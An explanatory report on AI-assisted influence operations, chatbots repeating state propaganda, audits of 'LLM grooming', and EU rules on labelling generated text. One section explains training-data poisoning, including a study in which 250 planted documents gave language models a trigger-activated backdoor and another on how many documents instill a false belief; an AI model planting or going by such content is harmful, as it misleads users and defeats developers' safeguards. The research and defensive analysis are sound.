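Both companies rate an operation's impact on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
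| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news outlets |
| 5 | To a celebrity or politician, who amplifies it |
| 6 | To a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

An operation's category depends on the furthest point its material reached, not on how many people saw it. A video with ten million views in a single online community is still in Category 1. A false story can be in Category 5 if one politician repeats it, even if few people hear of it. No category requires evidence that anybody changed their mind.

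### August: an institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted the website of the International Burke Institute. The site presents the institute as a community of experts based in Israel. It publishes reports on various countries and an index of their "sovereignty" that casts Russia in a favourable light.

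The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for English text, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. ChatGPT wrote posts that advertised the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. It also wrote replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute. One operator had it write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

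OpenAI checked a sample of 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. The articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Other material seems to be machine translation from a Slavic language. For example, an article on German politics calls the "traffic-light coalition" of red, yellow and green parties "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Unlike DC Weekly, which had used AI to produce its filler, the institute copied its filler and used AI to advertise it.

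The site's list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The site credited a copied article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the two names. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list also included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied the site's claim that it was a partner.

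The summary above Brandt's article overstates ChatGPT's role by saying the operation used it to build the institute, including its papers and index. OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles or country reports, though another company's model may have helped with them.

The institute disputes the accusations. According to a statement in The Jerusalem Post, it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The articles credited to the wrong authors contradict the claim of full attribution. The institute's connection with Israel is less clear, because a few real people there may have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

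Most of the posts got few views. The Telegram channels did better, with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although follower counts do not show how many people read a channel or whether all the followers are real. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. It was more concerned about the institute, which could lend authority to later claims. The operators were apparently already trying to build this authority. Brandt cites Meta's finding that they had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic research sites.

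### September: a radio station, 70 websites and three propaganda offices

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of its cases are influence operations. Anthropic put one in Category 4, three in Category 3, three in Category 2 and one in Category 1. It did not rate the remaining case, in which four people produced material for Russian state media.

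The Category 4 operation used Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set up the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. Anthropic's user was a Russian speaker in Bangui, probably the local media coordinator for Politology, Wagner's influence branch. Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over Politology in late 2023.

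This user chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that attacked France and favoured the country's government and Russia. Claude also did much of the station's office work. It drafted a system for scoring the staff's articles and employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user then asked it which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scores were politically weighted, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to accusations from anonymous sources.

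The station broadcast this material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. That is enough for Category 4, but Anthropic gives no audience figures. The station had been on the air for years before Claude was available, so the rating reflects its existing access to listeners more than the quality of Claude's scripts.

LKM Company, an advertising agency in France, produced far more content and had no existing audience. It ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists, a matching X account for each site and more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news reports, sometimes slanting the same report in opposite directions for different audiences. The agency's software prompted Claude to write every article in a fixed format that the software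 could publish automatically, with three or four links to other pages on the site to improve its search ranking.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little visible response from real people, and Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before the sites could build an audience. But the sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers no action before December, so LKM had at least two and a half months to find readers. Its failure suggests that publishing thousands of articles does not by itself attract an audience, although some sites might have found one with more time.

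It is also uncertain who paid for the articles. The network's political position varied from site to site, which fits a company that works for different clients. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, and counted 318 articles about Congo that mostly supported the Congolese government. These were under 4% of the total, so if a customer paid for them, most of the output had some other purpose.

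The Iranian case involved more planning than publishing. Anthropic banned three accounts and linked each to a state propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office that worked from a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals, descriptions of false identities and lists of people to target. One set of documents planned the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

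Claude also rewrote official intelligence bulletins for different audiences, in six languages, so that they seemed to come from independent writers. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the operation attributed false claims to the Western research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. In Mashhad, dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services under false identities and paid to promote it on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Claude is blocked in Iran, so the users hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

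Anthropic rated this operation Category 3 because the material appeared on several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But those channels were already sympathetic to the message, and the ones Anthropic presents as evidence had a Persian-speaking audience inside Iran, so they don't show that the operation reached the foreign audiences in its plans. The Iranian operation and LKM's network both stayed mostly on friendly or fake channels, yet their ratings differ, so a difference of one category may not mean much.

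### October: the reports of Dark Clark

On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark and an Iranian one it calls Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5, though its operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork.

The operation targeted Latin America. Most of it seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some of it to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly asked ChatGPT to write reports on their work for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use ChatGPT to create campaign material.

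Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that ChatGPT wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online. Fact-checkers responded to at least some of the false claims, and officials issued denials.

The operators also used an invented person, Mia Clark, to run a front organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports, and much of what it published seems to have been their original research. OpenAI found no sign that these employees knew they were working for Russians. Their research made the centre harder to recognise as a front than a website full of generated articles would have been.

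### Why Dark Clark is in Category 5

The rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators reported to their superior that in May 2026 they had emailed schools posing as the regional education authority in Lima. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

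NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes what happened next. The table separates the operators' own account from other people's evidence.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operators sent schools a fake official email | Their own report to a superior |
| A Peruvian school held such an event | The Peruvian outlet Extra |
| The story reached Poland | A Polish news report |
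| A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera | The politician's public response |
| Anyone in Peru or Poland changed their opinion of Ukraine | None |

The politician's response put Dark Clark in Category 5. The story about the Ukrainian president's yachts would also be in Category 5 under the same rule, because JD Vance repeated it, so Dark Clark's rating is a record only among operations that OpenAI has disrupted. The rating also applies to the whole operation, including parts that ChatGPT may not have written. ChatGPT is known to have written the memo claiming credit for the email to the schools, but the published evidence does not show that it wrote the email itself.

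Such memos are poor evidence of success, because employees want to impress their superiors. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". Similarly, Anthropic could not verify the millions of views that a company selling fake engagement in Malaysia showed on its own dashboard. The evidence that the Peruvian hoax succeeded is stronger, because journalists independently reported the school event and the reaction in Poland. However, the claim that the email caused the event still rests largely on the operators' word.

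Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who exposed DC Weekly, told NPR that the Russian staff had used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this had helped get them caught. An AI company cannot read memos that staff write without using its models.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT much more for the campaign itself. They invented seven journalists and had ChatGPT polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also had it write emails offering the articles to editors. A company appeared to be running the campaign for a client, but OpenAI could not identify either one.

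Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of only six or seven a month. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. The site has since removed their author pages.

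The total includes republished articles, so editors made fewer than 100 separate decisions to accept one. Some articles needed no editor's approval, because one of the false authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. The Facebook figure is only an upper limit on one part of the audience, because most followers of a news outlet never see any particular article.

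The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few views, likes or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The same people used the same model for both, and the main difference was that the articles appeared in publications that already had readers. LKM's network published about 90 times as many articles, but on its own sites, and reached only Category 2.

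According to OpenAI, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. If OpenAI measured reach on the Breakout Scale, this pattern partly follows from the scale itself, which defines Category 4 by getting into mainstream news. But the engagement figures for the Iranian comments also support it, as does OpenAI's experience from before 2026. In 2024, Nimmo told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that AI increased the volume of content and improved translations but did not solve an operation's main problem, distribution.

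AI may still have indirectly helped the Iranian operation with distribution. Linvill told NPR that AI had produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. This is plausible, since an editor may well reject an article in awkward English before considering its argument. However, the operators used ChatGPT to improve their own articles, and nobody knows how many editors would have accepted the unpolished versions.

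### What AI companies can see

Without these reports, outside researchers could have found the articles under the false names, but they could not have read the operators' memos or seen which texts ChatGPT had polished. For this reason, Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that AI companies should report on misuse regularly, as social media companies already do.

A company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. Anthropic says it loses sight of operations once they go live, so it depends on public sources and other companies to find out what happened to a text. OpenAI has the same difficulty. In an earlier 2026 case, "Fish Food", it found that ChatGPT had generated batches of posts that later appeared on Telegram and X, but could not confirm how they got there, according to The Record.

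One organisation may also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the same actor was linked to an operation Anthropic had exposed and to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Politology may be another example. Anthropic connects it with the radio operation in Bangui, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark. If both connections are real, the same Russian organisation was using Claude in Africa and ChatGPT in Latin America, and neither company could have seen this from its own records. The companies now share information, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to its Kenyan case.

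OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see what happens when people run models on their own computers, as the network behind DC Weekly probably does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT after the model refused to help. The operation also had locally run models available. A ban or refusal can therefore lead an operation to continue where the companies cannot see it.

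The users whom companies catch may be the careless ones. The Iranian users named their own institutions, and the Russian users described their work in memos. A more disciplined group could use a model only for harmless-looking translations and never mention its purpose. These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted operations usually fail, because the most successful ones may be harder to detect.

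Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected its nine cases for being notable and novel, not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such operations are or what share reach an audience.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how the reports make them look. A report full of banned accounts makes a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. The Florida news station WDBO noted that Anthropic published its report while planning to go public. OpenAI had a more direct interest in its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes China-linked campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself. The description may be accurate, but OpenAI benefits if the public associates opposition to data centres with China.

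Anthropic put seven of its eight rated operations in Category 3 or below, which is some evidence that it was not exaggerating the danger. Outsiders have also confirmed parts of the companies' reports. Journalists found the Iranian articles, Meta removed accounts connected with the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared its information, and a tip from All Eyes On Wagner led Anthropic to the radio operation. Only the companies can read the prompts, so outsiders cannot check claims about what the operators asked for.

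### More and better text, with an uncertain effect

Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

The 2026 cases support the first part of this argument, though few operations combined quantity with quality. LKM produced thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read. Bogus Bylines wrote well enough to satisfy some editors, but produced a handful of articles a month. Brown and colleagues expected in 2020 that more reliable models would attract malicious users, and they have, but many of these users wanted help with editing, translation or administrative work more than they wanted original text.

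The cases provide almost no evidence about whether the operations changed public opinion. Unlike Goldstein's survey and the eight-week field experiment, they include no measurement of what readers believed. Nobody has published evidence of who read the 21 articles in the Middle East Monitor or what those readers now think about Iran, and the operators' reports to their superiors can't substitute for that evidence.

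## Propaganda that reaches readers through chatbots' answers

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a speaker in a video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct and claimed to be his former student. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The video was probably AI-generated, and the analysis company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516, the operation that had used DC Weekly. Jessica Brandt describes what happened next in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

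The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. The AI Overview that Google places above its search results also repeated it, and cited pages that did not mention the matter.

Once the video was online, somebody had in a sense accused Talarico, so answering only "yes" would have been literally correct but badly misleading. A useful answer would have added that the accusation came from a single unverified video. A correction was available later that day, when Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real Zyon Lewis had said he was not the man in the video. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment, and Brandt reports no correction by either company. She writes that the tools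 repeated the claim "at least in the hours after the video surfaced", which leaves open how long this went on.

Brandt argues that a chatbot gives a false claim more authority than a social media post does, and helps it reach a much broader audience. The greater authority is plausible, since participants in Costello's experiments did not think less of a model that had misled them. No figures support the claim about reach, because X counted the video's views but only Google and Microsoft know how many people asked their tools about it.

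### Search results and training data

Text planted on the web can get into a chatbot's answer through the training corpus or through retrieval. A page in the corpus has no effect until the developer releases a model trained on it, usually months later. With retrieval, a claim can appear in an answer within hours of publication and disappear as soon as the search returns better pages.

The Talarico answers almost certainly came from retrieval, because no developer trains and releases a new model overnight, although Brandt writes that language models "absorbed" the content. What the tools retrieved is less clear, because the pages cited in the AI Overview did not contain the claim. The AI Overview may have used a page without citing it, or repeated what the question suggested.

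When timing does not show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through web search, researchers can switch off search and ask again. If the claim still appears, it probably comes from the model's parameters. Researchers can also test whether the model completes distinctive phrases from a source word for word. If it does, that suggests the phrases were in its training data. Links in an answer are weaker evidence, because the sources a chatbot cites are not necessarily the ones it used.

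### The Pravda network

Much of the argument about planted text focuses on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in 2024 and found that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year.

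Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a report for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez write that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). John Mark Dougan, who allegedly runs the network behind DC Weekly, told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

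However, a tiny readership is weak evidence of this intention. LKM's 70 websites also had few readers, and a site that failed to attract people looks much the same from outside as one that was never meant to. Dougan's boast shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the Pravda network's operators share it.

### One answer in three, or one in twenty

Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked some of the same questions a few weeks later and found a much lower rate. Their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

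| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

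The two studies found links to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates, so they disagree mostly about what the chatbots did with the claims. The questions explain part of this disagreement. NewsGuard's full text, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for these, so all 151 bad answers could have come from the 300 slanted or malicious prompts.

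NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six accepted the premise that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, and the app was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or a no, which makes it much easier for a chatbot to reject the claim.

Wording cannot fully explain the difference in results, though, because both studies asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested said they had. The video of the burning was staged, and the story was a few weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit in early March 2025. Alyukov's team asked on 22 April, when the chatbots could find more corrections, including NewsGuard's report.

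Alyukov and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the links to Pravda, based on data voids, which are topics on which little reliable text exists. Researchers first used the term for search engines. None of the 96 answers to three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links came from answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Serious newspapers have no reason to write about laboratories that do not exist, so a search for them mostly returns pages by the people who invented the claim.

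The researchers therefore attribute these answers to a lack of good information rather than to manipulation, which was NewsGuard's explanation. They argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will also fill the voids, even if its operators don't intend it to. The reader gets the same answer either way, but the explanation matters more for the remedy, since reliable reporting on neglected topics would help against data voids even if nobody could shut the network down.

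Only four of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim used a Pravda link to support it, so the network was also not the main source of the wrong answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda, while Copilot linked to it in 28 of its 104 answers, mostly without endorsing the claim. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim still gave the network too much credit by presenting it as one side of "conflicting reports".

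### Audits in 2026

Later audits differ just as much, and again the questions and the scoring matter. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, including answers that repeated it in order to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in roughly 34% of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it), and Claude in roughly 20% (28% of those that repeated it).

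One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered eight times and gave a different answer each time, sometimes reporting that there was no evidence and sometimes stating the capture as fact. Someone who asked only once would not have known that the answers varied.

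GDI also tested a remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it in only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but one would expect this result if other sites had copied the claims.

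Demos, a British think tank, studied how language models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

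The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined the sources cited in 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Hostile states owned or influenced at least one cited source in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The rate was 20.9% for Russian-language answers about Sweden's election.

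The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these hostile citations. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of them, and the citations appeared most often on well-documented topics. These findings support neither explanation in the earlier dispute, a secret network or a shortage of reliable text. The rate of hostile citations also did not rise before the election, so the researchers blame the way the assistants choose sources more than any coordinated campaign.

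However, the answers were generally factual. A chatbot that cites a Russian state agency for the date of an election may give the correct date. But it also sends the reader to that agency, usually without saying who owns it, which could matter for the reader's next question. Data voids may still explain many false answers, even if they don't explain where chatbots get their citations.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an earlier audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots in five languages with questions about the war in Ukraine and found that language made little difference. It found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 in French and German. The topic mattered more, with twice as many such citations on peace talks as on Ukrainian refugees. But the audit did not test Russian, the language in which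 the Latvian study found the large gap.

Retrieval can also bypass bans on media outlets. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets.

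### State media in the training corpus

The best evidence that propaganda can also reach chatbots' answers through the training corpus concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl with two collections of Chinese news, one scripted by the government and one from an official app. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

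Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies and quotations elsewhere on the web, so a developer who excluded every official site would still train on most of this text.

To see whether such text changes what a model writes, the researchers trained Llama 2, a small open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on additional documents. Nearly 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted news articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages or unscripted state news also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

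Commercial models show a similar pattern, though nobody outside the companies can check their training data. They completed between 3% and 10% of distinctive state-media phrases word for word. Waight and colleagues report another test, in which nine people compared answers to the same political questions without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the national language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

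The differences between languages have other possible explanations, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to propaganda. The researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete the state-media phrases considerably more often. A favourable answer is not necessarily false. The effect can also arise without anyone planning it, because the Chinese government publishes material to influence Chinese readers and crawlers then collect that material.

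Languages with little text on the web are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media account for up to 17.8% of web training data in Uyghur. Propaganda can also enter training data through Wikipedia. Its contributors have regularly cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, and developers may give Wikipedia more weight in training than ordinary pages, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. The developers of one European model, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data and knew of nobody who had done so before.

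### What 250 planted documents can do

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to alter a language model (summarised in Davies and Gal, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number needed was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be impossible with trillions of tokens.

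The documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, according to TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes.

When a trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, learning whatever follows it in the planted documents lowers the model's loss there without raising it elsewhere. But a false claim about a well-known person conflicts with every page that says something different, so it does not follow that 250 articles could make a model state that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts.

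*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a better idea of how many documents it takes to instill a false belief. The researchers trained models on generated documents that treated a false fact as true. The models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before they accepted it, and more documents helped when the fact was implausible. This range is 8 to 40 times the number needed for the backdoor, even though the training was more concentrated on the false fact than training on the open web would be.

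The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day, but many are copies, which seem to influence a model less than the same number of different articles would. For one implausible fact in *Believe It or Not*, the model's answers reflected the belief 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, and 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. Developers also remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training. It remains unknown whether the network has changed any commercial model's parameters, and audits of chatbots that can search the web are poorly suited to finding out.

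### Generated text on the web

People publish generated text for many reasons besides propaganda, and crawlers collect that text too. Estimates of its volume depend heavily on what counts as generated. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It counted an article as generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to a model. By this measure, the generated share of new articles reached about half in November 2024 and then levelled off.

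Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, examined 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025. It detected some AI-generated text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely generated.

Both estimates also rely on detectors. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, which would not change the result much, but nobody knows how many generated texts it missed because they were carefully edited or came from fine-tuned models. Common Crawl contains fewer pages from publishers who block crawlers or charge for access, and those publishers probably publish more human writing. The share of pages that are generated also doesn't show how much generated text people read. Graphite found that generated articles made up only about 14% of the articles in Google's results.

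### Training models on their own output

Errors could build up if each new model learns from text generated by earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

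When language models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose that a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those sentences would then have no examples of the phrase and could not reproduce it for later models. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original human text in every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

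Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objected that the web does not delete its old pages whenever somebody publishes new ones. They compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the generated text to everything that came before. Small language models got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could prove why. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the generated data is an ever smaller part of the whole, and the error after n generations is at most

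first generation's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, and developers can filter what they collect. They even add generated text on purpose, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A sudden collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as they keep the human text.

But this work measured how well models predict text, and keeping the human text in the corpus does not make the generated text true. Of the ten reports about the warehouse fire, seven gave the wrong death toll. If a model trained on them wrote ten more articles at a temperature of 0.5, it would give the wrong toll in about 8.4 of them on average. The corpus would still contain all ten original reports, but the share of articles with the wrong toll would rise from 70% to 77%.

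## The European Union's rule on labelling generated text

Readers can rarely tell from an article whether a model wrote it, and detection software makes mistakes. The European Union has responded with Article 50 of its AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Whether or not the text is true, AI companies must mark what their models generate so that software can recognise it, and publishers must tell readers that some of this text is AI-generated.

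### Providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses such a system professionally, as a newspaper might. Someone who uses a chatbot only for homework or a hobby has no duties under Article 50.

Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the mark. The method must be effective, reliable, robust (able to survive alterations and deliberate attacks) and interoperable (different companies' detectors should work together). United Nations University notes that the rule requires all this only "as far as this is technically feasible".

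According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Grammar correction, minor polishing and translation do not need one. Source code and its comments are also exempt, so the rule will not help a programmer find out whether a model wrote a piece of software.

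Deployers must disclose that a model generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, courts, health, the environment and consumer safety. A generated fantasy novel needs no label. Neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because nobody has published it. Gemini's false answer about James Talarico would therefore not need a label under this rule, although a separate part of Article 50 requires providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.

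A deployer does not have to label a text if somebody has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

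### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
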